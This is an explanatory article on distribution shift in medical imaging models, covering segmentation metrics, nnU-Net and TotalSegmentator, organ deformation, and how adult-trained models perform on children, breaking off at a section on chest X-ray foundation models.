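# Distribution shift in medical imaging models caused by patient differences and organ deformation

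## How imaging models learn anatomy and why new patients can defeat them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data the model receives in use. Medical imaging models are mostly neural networks that read X-rays, computed tomography (CT, which computes a three-dimensional image from X-rays taken at many angles) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI, which uses magnetic fields and radio waves). Hospitals and researchers use them to measure organs, find disease, and plan or guide treatment. Some shifts come from machines, since a scanner from another manufacturer can give the same body a different contrast or texture. Others come from the body. A child's organs are small, a patient who has had surgery may have only one kidney, and a bladder that was empty on Monday can be full on Tuesday. A model can therefore fail on a new patient, or on a patient whose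 last scan it read correctly, even when the scanner and its settings have not changed.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 82 studies, starts from the observation that imaging models "frequently fail when deployed across hospitals, scanners, populations, or imaging protocols". Differences between patients' bodies can cause such failures on their own because of what the models do and what they learn from.

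### Tasks and training

Classification gives a whole image one label, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Segmentation labels every pixel, or every voxel (the 3D equivalent), to map where, for example, the liver ends and the stomach begins. Tracking follows a structure from one image to the next, such as a lung tumour that moves as the patient breathes.

Many segmentation networks descend from U-Net (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015). The first half of the network shrinks the image step by step, gathering information from a wider area each time. The second half enlarges it again, using finer detail copied from the first half at each size. The last layer gives every pixel a probability for each possible label.

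Training is repeated correction. Experts outline the organs on a set of scans, the network produces its own outlines, a loss function puts a number on the disagreement, and an optimiser nudges the network's weights in whatever direction lowers that number. U-Net used cross-entropy, which at each pixel equals −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0. Over n labelled scans, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

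(1/n) · Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a scan, yᵢ the expert's outline and f_θ the network. No term in this sum refers to any patient outside the n.

Developers check for that gap by holding back some labelled scans, using a validation set to monitor training and a test set to score the finished model. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that the test score reliably predicts performance on future patients only if those patients resemble the ones in the test set, and often they do not. They add that once the model is in a hospital, new scans arrive without expert labels, so nobody can compute the score that would reveal the failure. Test-time adaptation, one family of remedies, therefore tunes the model on the unlabelled scans.

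### Measuring an outline

The usual score for a segmentation is the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted region A and the reference region B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions, and many papers give it in per cent. Its dependence on size matters a good deal when patients differ in size. Suppose a model outlines a spherical organ of radius r (in millimetres) and places the boundary 1 mm too far in, all the way round. The prediction lies wholly inside the reference, so the overlap is simply the smaller sphere, and the factor 4π/3 cancels:

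Dice = 2(r − 1)³ / (r³ + (r − 1)³)

If a model outlines a spherical organ 1 mm too small all round, its Dice score, which measures overlap with the true region, is 0.95 at a radius of 30 mm but 0.68 at 5 mm, because the missing shell is a much larger share of the small sphere. (For small errors of δ millimetres, Dice is roughly 1 − 3δ/(2r), where r is the radius in millimetres.) A model's lower score on a small organ than on a large one may therefore partly reflect geometry rather than a less accurate boundary. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) warns of this effect and also warns that predictions with very different shapes can have the same Dice score.

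For both reasons, many studies also report a distance between the outlines, where lower is better. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. It is 1 mm for both spheres. A single stray voxel can determine this maximum, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022) illustrates. The 95% Hausdorff distance avoids this by using the 95th percentile of the point-to-outline distances instead.

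Comparing 95% Hausdorff distances within one study is safer than comparing them across papers, because software tools compute the metric differently. Some tools pool the distances from both directions before taking the percentile, some take a percentile in each direction and keep the larger, and one averages the two. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, ran 11 open-source tools on the same pairs of outlines. They found deviations of more than 100 mm even for the plain Hausdorff distance, supposedly the simplest case, and that switching tools could by itself produce a statistically significant "improvement".

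### nnU-Net and TotalSegmentator

nnU-Net ("no new net"), a program that appears constantly in this field, configures and trains a U-Net for whatever labelled dataset a user supplies. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues based it on the hypothesis that a well-configured plain U-Net is hard to beat (*Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, 2019). The program first records a "fingerprint" of the dataset, made up of image sizes, voxel spacing, intensity statistics, scan type, and the number of labels and cases. Fixed rules turn the fingerprint into settings, such as how large a block of the scan the network processes at once and how many times it halves the resolution. Training then runs for 1,000 rounds of 250 small batches, with a loss that adds a Dice-based term to cross-entropy. Finally, the program compares two-dimensional, three-dimensional and two-stage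 versions on held-out parts of the training data and keeps the best version or combination.

nnU-Net set a new best result on 29 of 49 target structures in public competitions. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) retested newer designs on six datasets under equal conditions and found that most failed to beat the original, although larger U-Nets improved results on the harder datasets. An outdated architecture is therefore unlikely to explain why an nnU-Net fails on an unfamiliar group of patients. The training data are a more likely cause, and nnU-Net's dataset fingerprint doesn't record patients' age, sex or surgical history.

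TotalSegmentator is a pretrained nnU-Net. To build it, Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues (2022) randomly sampled CT scans from the archive of University Hospital Basel and labelled 104 structures in 1,204 of them, including organs, bones, muscles and vessels. Labelling so many scans entirely by hand was impractical, so the team outlined the structures in five patients, trained a first network on them, corrected its output on further patients, and retrained it, repeating the cycle until a person had reviewed every scan. On 65 held-out patients, the final model reached a Dice score of 0.943. Its typical errors were missing parts of the colon or iliac arteries and swapped labels on neighbouring ribs or vertebrae. In a coarser version with 3 mm voxels, the Dice score fell to 0.840, but the share of the surface within 3 mm of the reference stayed at 0.966.

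Anyone can download the model, and people use it on a large scale. *Annotating anatomy and pathology in the National Lung Screening Trial* (2026) ran it on 126,088 CT series from 26,194 people. Few of those outlines can have had a human check, so it matters whom the training data left out. Wasserthal and colleagues excluded 40 series because the annotator could not make out certain structures, for instance where disease had badly distorted them. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it removes some of the most unusual anatomy from both the training and test sets. The later MRI version, described in *TotalSegmentator MRI* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Berger and colleagues, 2024), covers 80 structures and excluded everyone under 18.

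### Kinds of shift

Statisticians describe a set of labelled scans by its joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of scan x and label y. Distribution shift means that the training version differs from the deployment version:

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_deploy(x, y)

This definition is too broad to be useful because it does not distinguish a new scanner from a new kind of patient. Castro and colleagues make it usable with two additions. They introduce a third variable, z, for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly and the scan measures imperfectly. They also ask whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image, which they test by asking whether editing the image before it was labeled could have changed the label. Editing a scan could change an outline later drawn on it, so the image causes the label in that case. A biopsy result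 would stay the same, because the disease shapes the anatomy, which then shapes the image.

For outlines, the chain runs from anatomy to scan to label, and the joint distribution splits into matching factors:

p(z, x, y) = p(z) · p(x | z) · p(y | x)

For labels such as biopsy results, the joint distribution of the label y, the anatomy z and the image x factors into p(y) · p(z | y) · p(x | z). Each kind of shift is a change in one of these factors.

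| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | p(z), the range of anatomies | Patients are older, or of different ancestry |
| Acquisition | p(x \| z), how anatomy becomes an image | A 3-tesla research MRI scanner gives way to a 1.5-tesla clinical one |
| Annotation | p(y \| x), how experts label an image | Trainees draw the outlines instead of senior radiologists |
| Prevalence | p(y), how common the disease is | A study with many cancers precedes use in routine screening |
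| Manifestation | p(z \| y), how disease alters anatomy | The same diagnosis goes with different physical changes |

Clinical writing often uses "population shift" more loosely, for any shift caused by different patients, including differences in disease and medical history as well as age, sex, ancestry and body size. The loose sense is practical for a hospital that has new patients, but an argument by Castro and colleagues, which at first seems reassuring, requires the strict sense. If only p(z) changes, the rule that connects image to outline, p(y | x), stays the same, so a model that has learned the rule can apply it unchanged to the new population. By this argument, a segmentation network should still work on new patients.

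These guarantees hold only if the training data cover the range of anatomies that occur in use. A standard correction for population shift gives each training scan the weight p_deploy(x)/p_train(x), so that under-represented patients count for more. This can correct for a group that is rare in the training data, but not for one that is absent, because the denominator is then zero and there are no scans to weight. Much therefore depends on whether a new patient is unusual but within the training range or outside it, and this cannot be determined directly from images with millions of voxels.

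Real datasets also shift in several ways at once, so the size of any one effect is hard to establish. Wasserthal and colleagues tested TotalSegmentator on CT scans from Vanderbilt University, in the United States. On the 13 organs labeled in both datasets, its Dice score was 0.932 on scans from Basel, where its training data came from, and 0.849 on the Vanderbilt scans. An nnU-Net trained on the Vanderbilt data also scored lower on the Vanderbilt scans (0.839) than on those from Basel (0.871). A good part of TotalSegmentator's drop is therefore probably due to images that are harder to segment or organ outlines that were drawn differently, rather than to new patients.

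A comparison by Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues isolates shift better. An nnU-Net trained on AMOS, a public collection of abdominal scans, scored 0.907 on AMOS's own MRI test scans but 0.560 on MRI scans mostly from Basel. TotalSegmentator MRI scored 0.838 on the same Basel scans, so more accurate segmentation was possible. It scored only 0.807 on the AMOS scans, which means each network did better on test scans from its own dataset. Several possible causes are still mixed together, because the Basel scans came from a wide variety of MRI settings and their reference outlines were made by correcting earlier networks' predictions.

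### One patient, many scans

Castro and colleagues do not list changes in a patient's own anatomy as a separate type of shift. In this within-patient shift, z differs between two scans of one person or during a single scan. *Anatomy-informed Data Augmentation for Enhanced Prostate Cancer Detection* (Kovacs, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) describes it for the prostate, which changes shape with muscle contraction, breathing and, above all, the filling of the bladder and rectum. An MRI examination captures only one of these states, and a repeat examination will almost never capture the same one.

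Test scores give little protection here, because they are averages over patients. If 99 patients score 0.95 and one scores 0, the mean is still 0.94. For a one-off measurement in a large study that may be tolerable. Radiotherapy is different, since it delivers its dose over many sessions, called fractions, and the same person comes back for each. Write the error on scan j of patient i as

eᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + wᵢⱼ

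where μ is the average error over everyone, bᵢ is the part that persists because of something particular about this patient's anatomy, and wᵢⱼ is the part that varies from day to day. Averaged over many patients, b and w cancel out and the test score reports μ. Averaged over thirty scans of one patient, w may cancel but bᵢ remains, and every fraction repeats it. Nor does w always cancel. If a tumour shrinks steadily through the course, the daily errors can drift in one direction. A test set with one scan per patient cannot separate b from w at all, so it cannot show how a model will behave over a course of treatment.

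### Deformation fields and registration

When the same patient returns, there is an alternative to segmenting from scratch: work out how the tissue has moved and carry the old outline along. A deformation field records that movement. For each point x in today's scan it gives the place φ(x) = x + u(x) where the same tissue lay in an earlier scan, u(x) being the displacement. Computing such a field is called registration. With today's scan as the fixed image F and the earlier one as the moving image M, the standard method looks for the φ that minimises

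mismatch(F, M∘φ) + α · penalty(φ)

where M∘φ is the earlier scan after warping. The mismatch may be as simple as the sum of squared differences in brightness.

The penalty is necessary because the images alone do not determine the displacement field. The interior of a healthy liver looks much the same throughout on CT, so a field that shuffles points around inside it can match the images as well as the true motion does. Reithmeir, Spieker and colleagues (2024) note in *From Model Based to Learned Regularization in Medical Image Registration* that many solutions exist but only a few are anatomically possible. The most common penalty grows with how abruptly the displacement changes from point to point, so it favours smooth fields. The weight α balances this penalty against image matching, and researchers typically tune it by hand. If α is too low, the field fits noise or even folds, so that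 two pieces of tissue land in the same place, and if it is too high, the field is too stiff to follow the organ. The Jacobian determinant of φ, a local ratio of volumes, reveals folds because it is negative there. It equals 1 where volume stays the same, exceeds 1 where the mapping expands, and lies between 0 and 1 where it contracts.

The assumption that tissue deforms smoothly is not always true. The lung slides along the chest wall during a breath, so tissue on either side of that boundary moves differently. After an operation, some tissue in the first scan has no counterpart in the second. Newer methods train a network on many pairs of images to output the deformation field for a new pair almost immediately. Training fixes both the smoothness setting and the range of motion the network has learned, so a registration network is as vulnerable to distribution shift as a segmentation network.

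### Artificial warps in training

Developers can also use deformation fields to make more training data. They seldom have enough labelled scans, so they train on altered copies as well, which is called data augmentation. Warping the available patients into new shapes seems like a natural way to fill gaps in the training anatomy. Ronneberger and colleagues warped images to train U-Net in 2015, when one of their training sets had just 30 microscope images of a fruit fly larva's nerve cord. They placed random displacement vectors on a coarse 3-by-3 grid, drew each from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and interpolated between them to get a smooth field. They applied the same field to the image and the expert's labels so that the two still matched. They considered these random elastic deformations the key to training with very few labelled images.

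Random elastic warps that suit images of cells under a microscope may not suit scans of a human abdomen. A random deformation field does not vary with tissue type, so it bends a vertebra as readily as a bladder. No smooth, invertible warp of a normal abdomen produces one without a spleen. A warp from adult to infant proportions may well exist, but random sampling would almost never produce it. Stronger warps add variety but make the anatomy less plausible. *SymTC* (2024), a study of lower-spine MRI, reported impractical shapes at a strength setting of 0.5 and used 0.25 instead. The standard augmentation list that Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues gave for nnU-Net includes rotation, scaling, mirroring, noise, blur and contrast changes, but no elastic warps.

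Kovacs and colleagues compared random warps with anatomical ones. Their method takes the outline of the rectum or bladder, blurs it, and uses the gradient of the blurred shape as the deformation field:

V = C · ∇(G_σ * S)

Here S is 1 inside the organ and 0 outside, G_σ is the Gaussian blur, and C sets the strength and direction. The gradient is steepest at the organ's wall and fades with distance, so nearby tissue shifts as though the organ had filled or emptied. They trained nnU-Nets to detect prostate cancer on 619 MRI examinations and tested them on 155. At a fixed operating point, the F₁ score, which penalizes both missed cancers and false alarms, was 57.3% with simple augmentation, 57.0% with random elastic warps added, and 62.4% with rectum and bladder warps added instead. The last model also found four more of the 76 lesions than the model with simple augmentation. On a second patient-level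 measure, the model with random warps scored 38.9% and the one with simple augmentation 44.3%, but the standard deviations were 12 to 14 points, so this is weak evidence that random warps do harm. All the examinations came from one institution, so it remains unknown whether the method helps with patients unlike those in the training data.

Realism may not be the whole explanation either. *Semi-supervised Task-driven Data Augmentation for Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) reports that random elastic warps improved results more than simpler transformations did, and that warps a network had learned to generate improved them further. Yet the generated images did not always look realistic, and the researchers concluded that realism might be neither necessary nor optimal. Random warps can probably make a network more reliable within the range of anatomy it was trained on, but there is much less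 reason to expect them to supply anatomy missing from the training scans.

### How much the scanner matters

When a model fails in a new hospital, the usual alternative explanation to patient differences is acquisition shift, and its size depends on the type of scan. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) split each of seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer, trained classifiers on one side and tested them on both, repeating this ten times. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). Changing the manufacturer lowered AUC by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT.

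The order is plausible, but the first two figures rest on few comparisons. Most of the average MRI loss comes from one prostate model trained on Siemens scans, which fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on other makes. The other three MRI comparisons average a loss of only 0.034. The X-ray figure comes from one Brazilian dataset, with a loss of 0.018 in one direction and 0.116 in the other. Scanners also differ in which hospitals use them, and hospitals differ in their patients, so all of these figures may include some population shift.

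The CT result comes from four datasets and is more consistent, with a loss of no more than 0.056 in any comparison. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the more standardised way CT scanners produce images. They tested only classification and suspect that segmentation may be more sensitive. Still, when a CT model does far worse on one group of patients than on another, it makes sense to suspect the patients' anatomy and how experts labelled it before suspecting the scanner.

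## Adult-trained models used on children

Many imaging models are trained only on adults and then used on children. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies that applied such models to children without adapting them, and 18 reported a loss of performance. Performance was usually worst in children up to the age of two. One of the older programs in the review, which outlines the lungs on chest X-rays, had a Dice score of 95.4% in adults, 93.8% at ages 11 to 17, 83.2% at ages 2 to 10, and 36.8% in children under two. Hospitals get little warning of this from product labels. Laborie and colleagues cite a count in which only four of 213 regulated radiology devices were clearly labelled for use in children.

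Children differ from the adults in a training set in body size, proportions and diseases, and their scans often come from different hospitals. The right remedy depends on which of these differences makes the model less accurate. If size were the only cause, a hospital could enlarge the scans and keep using the adult model.

### Enlarging the scan or retraining the model

Most of the evidence on CT comes from one public dataset, Pediatric-CT-SEG, which holds 359 scans of children up to age 16, taken on three scanners. Four of the studies below use it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate datasets.

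Chatterjee, Kanhere and colleagues (2024), in *Children Are Not Small Adults*, ran TotalSegmentator on this collection and on 300 adult scans, also from outside the model's own dataset. The mean Dice score was 0.81 in the adults and 0.73 in the children. It fell from 0.69 to 0.41 for the right adrenal gland, from 0.68 to 0.35 for the left and from 0.67 to 0.47 for the duodenum, but by only 0.06 for the pancreas. Kumar, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Auto-Segmentation Network for Pediatric Computed Tomography Data Sets*, added 100 children from a cancer centre and trained their own nnU-Nets. Their adult-trained networks scored below 0.5 for the bladder and spleen at ages 0 to 2, but segmented the liver and kidneys well at every age. They found no significant difference between scanners, which suggests that the children's anatomy was the cause.

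Liu, Valanarasu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Robust Segmentation Across All Age Groups via Continual Learning*, measured the performance loss by age and tested ways to reduce it. They used the 19 labels that the child collection shares with TotalSegmentator's adult dataset. The simplest method was to enlarge each child's scan 1.5 times before running the unmodified TotalSegmentator on it. They also trained nnU-Nets on adults only, on children only, on a mixture, and on adults and then children. The table gives the mean Dice scores in per cent, by age in years.

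| Model | 0–3 | 4–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 | 13–16 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TotalSegmentator | 53.1 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 83.8 |
| TotalSegmentator, scans enlarged | 66.7 | 70.2 | 66.5 | 77.2 | 71.8 | – |
| nnU-Net, adults only | 57.3 | 65.6 | 62.7 | 78.3 | 75.2 | 91.4 |
| nnU-Net, children only | 81.8 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 81.3 | 72.2 |
| nnU-Net, mixture | 81.8 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 86.9 | 81.8 | 90.7 |
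| nnU-Net, adults then children | 81.4 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 86.2 | 80.3 | 73.2 |
| The same, with a quarter of the adult scans kept | 83.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 87.6 | 83.5 | 90.0 |

In the youngest group, TotalSegmentator scored 30.7 points below its adult level. Enlarging the scans recovered 13.6 of those points, or 44%. The adult score may be the wrong target, though, because the adult scans come from a different dataset. The child-trained network shows what was achievable on the same children. Enlargement closed 47% of the gap between TotalSegmentator and that network at ages 0 to 3, 36% at 4 to 6, 24% at 7 to 9, 16% at 10 to 12 and 5% at 13 to 16. The benefit shrinks as the children approach adult size, as expected if enlargement corrects for small body size.

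The child-trained network's score is still an inflated benchmark, because its training and test scans came from the same collection. The network learned the characteristics of that collection's scanners and its annotators' habits as well as children's anatomy. Such habits can differ between datasets. According to Laborie and colleagues, Chatterjee's team left out the oesophagus because annotators had drawn its borders differently in the adult and child datasets.

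The results for teenagers give a rough idea of how much differences in scanners and labelling matter. At 13 to 16 they are close to adult size, yet TotalSegmentator still scored 10 points below the child-trained network, and enlargement made almost no difference. If scanners and labelling account for about 10 points at every age, enlargement recovered 13.6 of the remaining 18.7 points in the youngest children, or about 73%. The assumption is crude, since the effect of a dataset's quirks may vary with age, but it suggests that enlargement can recover more than 47% of the loss caused by anatomy.

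### Small organs and low Dice scores

Part of a small child's low Dice score could be an artefact of the measure, because the same error in millimetres lowers the score more for a small organ (as with the two spheres in the previous section). Two of Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this artefact is minor here. First, the child-trained network did as well at ages 0 to 3 as at 13 to 16, although the organs were much smaller. Second, TotalSegmentator also did worse on young children when scored by the share of each organ's surface that lay within a set tolerance of the expert's outline, a measure on which a one-millimetre error counts the same whatever the organ's size. Its score fell from 91.1% in adults to 51.7% at ages 0 to 3, a larger drop than in Dice.

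The artefact should be worst in the adrenal glands, which are tiny even in adults. Adult-trained networks lost 0.28 and 0.33 in Dice on these glands, and Chatterjee and colleagues' child-trained and fine-tuned networks regained more than 0.2. The glands were just as small for those networks, so small size can explain at most about a third of the loss, and some of that third probably has other causes.

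Size matters mainly because the network has not learned to recognise organs that small. *AI segmentation requires accounting for brain size to maintain performance* (Dorfschmidt, Mak and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of this. It studied SynthSeg, a brain-segmentation network that learns from synthetic images. A program makes these images from maps of adult brains, giving each tissue a random brightness so that the network cannot rely on any particular MRI contrast. This is useful in infants, whose grey matter is brighter than their white matter at birth and darker later. The program also rescales each brain at random, by up to 20% along each axis. Shrinking all three axes by 20% leaves about half the volume (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), but a newborn's cerebrum has only about a quarter of the adult volume. SynthSeg's training therefore covers the contrast of an infant scan, at least in principle,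 but not the size of the brain.

SynthSeg also predicts its own Dice score for each group of structures, and its developers advise users to reject a scan if the lowest prediction is under 0.65. None of 1,493 scans from infants under three months passed. Dorfschmidt and colleagues then used a growth chart to change the voxel size recorded in each file, so that a brain of average size for its age would appear adult-sized. They also cropped out the neck, shoulders and empty space, which take up more of the image in a small patient. At ages 0 to 2, the pass rate rose from 36% to 91%.

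Accuracy improved much less than the pass rate. On 57 scans of infants aged one to nine months with expert outlines, rescaling raised the Dice score of the worst-segmented tissue by 0.05 on average, and cropping added no further gain. The pass rate, however, rose because of cropping. Rescaling alone did not improve the predicted scores, probably because SynthSeg averages its prediction over the whole image, including regions with no brain. A good deal of the rise from 36% to 91% therefore came from fixing the quality check. Rescaling does improve the segmentation itself, but Dorfschmidt and colleagues caution that newborn brains "are not simply rescaled adults", since cortical thickness and folding depth follow their own growth curves.

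Fat between the abdominal organs makes their edges visible on CT, and children have less of it than adults. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported on work with 1,731 children's CT examinations by Elanchezhian Somasundaram's team at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. The team named organ size and the amount of this fat as two ways children differ from adults. Enlarging a child's scan to match adult organ size does not add the missing fat.

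### Catastrophic forgetting and rehearsal

If rescaling is not enough, the model has to be trained on children's scans, and the least resource-intensive way is to continue training an adult model on them. A well-known hazard of this fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse at what it learned first. Liu and colleagues' network, trained on adults and then on children, scored 73.2% on adults, down from 91.4% for adult training alone and barely above the 72.2% for a network trained without adult scans.

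Fine-tuning an adult-trained model on children's scans can make it less accurate on adults. The first stage of training minimises the average loss over the adult scans, L_adults(θ). The second stage starts from the resulting weights but minimises the loss over the children's scans, L_children(θ). Some updates that lower the loss on children raise it on adults, and nothing counteracts them because L_children(θ) doesn't include the adult scans. After enough updates, the model works well only on children.

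Rehearsal puts some of the adult scans back. During the second stage the network trains on all the children plus a random share p of the adults, so the optimiser minimises something closer to

L_children(θ) + w · L_adult sample(θ)

where w grows with p. An update that spoils the network's performance on adults now raises the total, and later updates push back against it. With p at 25%, Liu and colleagues' network scored 90.0% on adults and 83.0% at ages 0 to 3. Raising p to 100% brought the adult score to 90.6% and lowered the youngest group's to 81.5%.

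These last differences are small, and the study reports no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. Training on adults and children together from the start did nearly as well (90.7% and 81.8%). The stronger argument for rehearsal is convenience, because a developer who already has an adult model can reuse it. However, rehearsal requires the original adult scans, which the buyer of a commercial product will rarely have.

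Forgetting isn't always so severe. Laborie and colleagues describe a brain-segmentation model fine-tuned on a group of 30 young children, with a fifth of the group held out for testing. Its Dice score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 on the children and fell only from 0.715 to 0.698 on adults. With adult scans mixed into the fine-tuning data, the adult score fell only to 0.704.

### Separating four choices in training

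Developers who adapt an adult model usually change several things together, which makes it hard to tell what helped. Kirscher, Faisan and colleagues (2025), in *PSAT*, varied four choices in nnU-Net:

- the training plan, meaning the settings that nnU-Net derives from a dataset's fingerprint, such as how it resamples the scans, which can come from adults, children or both
- the learning set, meaning the scans that the network actually trains on
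- the augmentation, either nnU-Net's standard one, which by their figures shrinks structures by up to 29% in volume, or a stronger one that goes to 50%
- the transfer method, which is fine-tuning on children, rehearsal with both groups, or neither.

They tested the networks on adults, on held-out scans from the public child collection, and on 50 children with a wide range of cancers from their own institution, whose scans were not used in training. The table gives Dice scores (in per cent) averaged over the seven organs that the study reports for all three groups: bladder, oesophagus, left kidney, pancreas, prostate, spleen and stomach. The nnU-Nets trained on adults only and on adults and then children use the adult plan, and the other two use the plan that matches their training data.

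| Training | Adults | Public child collection | Unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| TotalSegmentator as supplied | 92.6 | 72.3 | 67.7 |
| Adults only | 92.1 | 69.9 | 60.3 |
| Adults only, with stronger shrinking | 92.4 | 74.3 | 67.9 |
| Children only | 75.4 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Adults and children together | 91.7 | 84.4 | 75.0 |
| Adults, then fine-tuning on children | 75.9 | 75.9 | 64.6 |
| Adults, then rehearsal with both | 91.3 | 82.4 | 75.0 |

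As suspected, Liu and colleagues' child-trained network had a smaller advantage at the unseen hospital. It beat TotalSegmentator by 13.7 points on the public collection that supplied its training scans but by only 5.9 points at the hospital, so more than half of the apparent benefit of training on children was specific to that collection. Adding adults to the training set lowered scores slightly on the public collection and raised them slightly at the hospital, perhaps because the adult scans came from many institutions. The gain at the hospital was only 1.4 points, however, and the study's significance tests compare each network with the ready-made products, so they don't show which training set is better.

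Age cannot explain why some organs were hard to outline at the unseen hospital. The adult-trained network outlined the left kidney as well in children in the public dataset (95%) as in adults (94%), but scored only 73% at the unseen hospital, where the children were of similar age. Tumours next to the kidney or different scanning protocols are likelier explanations. No network scored above 52% on the pancreas at that hospital, regardless of its training data.

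Shrinking the adults' organs more strongly during training raised the bladder score from 66% to 80% on the public collection and from 66% to 84% at the unseen hospital, without worsening results in adults. The prostate score rose from 13% to 24% and from 14% to 36%, while scores for most other organs changed by a few points at most. Giving the adult-trained network a child's training plan instead had a similar effect on the bladder (79% and 82%). Combining the two methods added almost nothing, perhaps because both correct the same mismatch of scale. TotalSegmentator scored 78% and 85% on the bladder without either method. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that it benefits from learning 117 structures at once, so stronger shrinking may help such a model less.

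An adult prostate measures about 30 cm³ and a two-year-old's about 3 cm³. Kirscher and colleagues shrank an adult prostate to a tenth of its volume and set it beside a real child's prostate to show that matching the volume does not reproduce the child's organ. The best prostate result on the public collection was just 62%, from the network trained only on children.

Fine-tuning also failed on the prostate. When the team fine-tuned the adult network on children using its adult training plan, its Dice score for the prostate fell to 0 in every test group. They call this catastrophic forgetting, which fits the result in adults but explains the 0 in children less completely, since the network was training on children at the time and other networks learned the prostate from the same scans. Never predicting the prostate may have added little to the network's training loss, because a child's prostate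 fills so few voxels and half the patients have none. Two changes prevented the failure. With rehearsal, which kept the larger adult prostates in the training data, the score stayed at 80% in adults and 51% in the public children. Fine-tuning also worked if the adult network had used a training plan derived from both groups, with scores of 76% and 60%. A plan derived from children alone gave worse results, because the adult network then failed to adapt at all and its score for the left kidney in the public children dropped to 24%.

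Training time also matters when choosing between these methods. Full retraining took about 25 hours, rehearsal 10 and fine-tuning 2.5. Fine-tuning is the fastest, but an average score across many organs can easily hide a complete failure on one of them.

### Hearts, where only infants were hard

Three studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that adult-trained models do not always fail on children. In *VIDS-Seg*, Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026) trained networks to outline the heart's left ventricle on ultrasound, using a Stanford collection of more than 10,000 adult examinations, and tested them on 5,796 images of children. Dice scores exceeded 0.90 in every age group from one year upwards, but dropped to about 0.84 or 0.85 in infants under one. Three quite different methods showed the same drop, so the images are a more likely cause than a flaw in one network.

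Toddlers are much smaller than adults, so size alone should have worsened the model's performance on them too. One possible reason it didn't, which the study did not test, is that the ultrasound operator sets the image depth to suit the patient, so a toddler's heart may fill about as much of the frame as an adult's. Fischer and Özkan Elsen point to infants' different heart proportions, faster heartbeat and different windows between the ribs. Changing the depth would not correct any of these differences.

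Fischer and Özkan Elsen propose a method for flagging such failures without retraining. It freezes a trained U-Net except for the last layer. A second, small network compares the new image with the training images and sets a range of plausible weights for that layer. This range should widen when the image is unfamiliar. The program then draws 20 sets of weights, averages the resulting outlines, and marks a pixel as uncertain if its average probability is close to 50%. In infants, the correlation between marked uncertainty and actual error was 0.52, against 0.39 for an ensemble of ten separately trained U-Nets. The method also separated infants with weak pumping function from the rest with an AUC of 0.94, against 0.90 for the ensemble. Its outlines were no more accurate overall, and they concede that the uncertainty signal may not yet be good enough to use as an alarm on its own.

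### Tumours

Wilms tumour is a kidney cancer of early childhood. In *From Adult Renal Masses to Pediatric Wilms Tumors*, de Boer, Buser and colleagues (2026) trained an nnU-Net on MRI scans of adults with other kidney tumours and cysts, and tested it on 45 children aged seven months to nine years. The model's median Dice score was 0.86 on tumours and cysts in adults and 0.85 on the children's tumours. A network trained on children reached 0.90 on the same children's tumours. The team expected the adult model to do better on older children, but it did not do so systematically.

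The similar median Dice scores of 0.86 and 0.85 are misleading, because organ size here has the opposite effect from before. The children's tumours had a median volume of 200 ml, against 15 ml for the adults' solid tumours, and the same boundary error lowers the Dice score less on a larger target. The outlines were considerably further off in children, with a median 95% Hausdorff distance of 11.0 mm against 6.3 mm in adults. The adult model also scored 0 in five children, which the median does not show. In three of them, all under ten months old, it found neither kidney nor tumour. There may be no steady trend with age between one and nine, but the model again broke down in the youngest children.

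Some of the child-trained network's lead comes from its being scored by cross-validation within the cohort it was trained on, which was new to the adult model. The comparison still favored the child-trained network, and de Boer and colleagues could not show that the adult model's score was within 0.03 of the child-trained network's.

Adult-trained models can perform far worse on other childhood tumours. *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma*, a study of a liver cancer in young children, reports a Dice score of 0.55 for an adult-trained model on CT and 0.86 for a child-trained one. De Boer and colleagues think their model may have benefited from a broad training label, "renal mass", that covered several kinds of tumour and cyst. A model trained on a single adult disease would lack that variety, which might explain the lower score, but the two studies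 differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### Foundation models and chest X-rays

Foundation models are trained on very large and varied sets of images, so they may work better on children. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, tested six of them and two conventional networks on chest X-rays from adults and children. They first adapted each model to five labels, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis, using only adult images. They did this at three depths: training only a new final layer, also retraining the last block of the network, and retraining everything.

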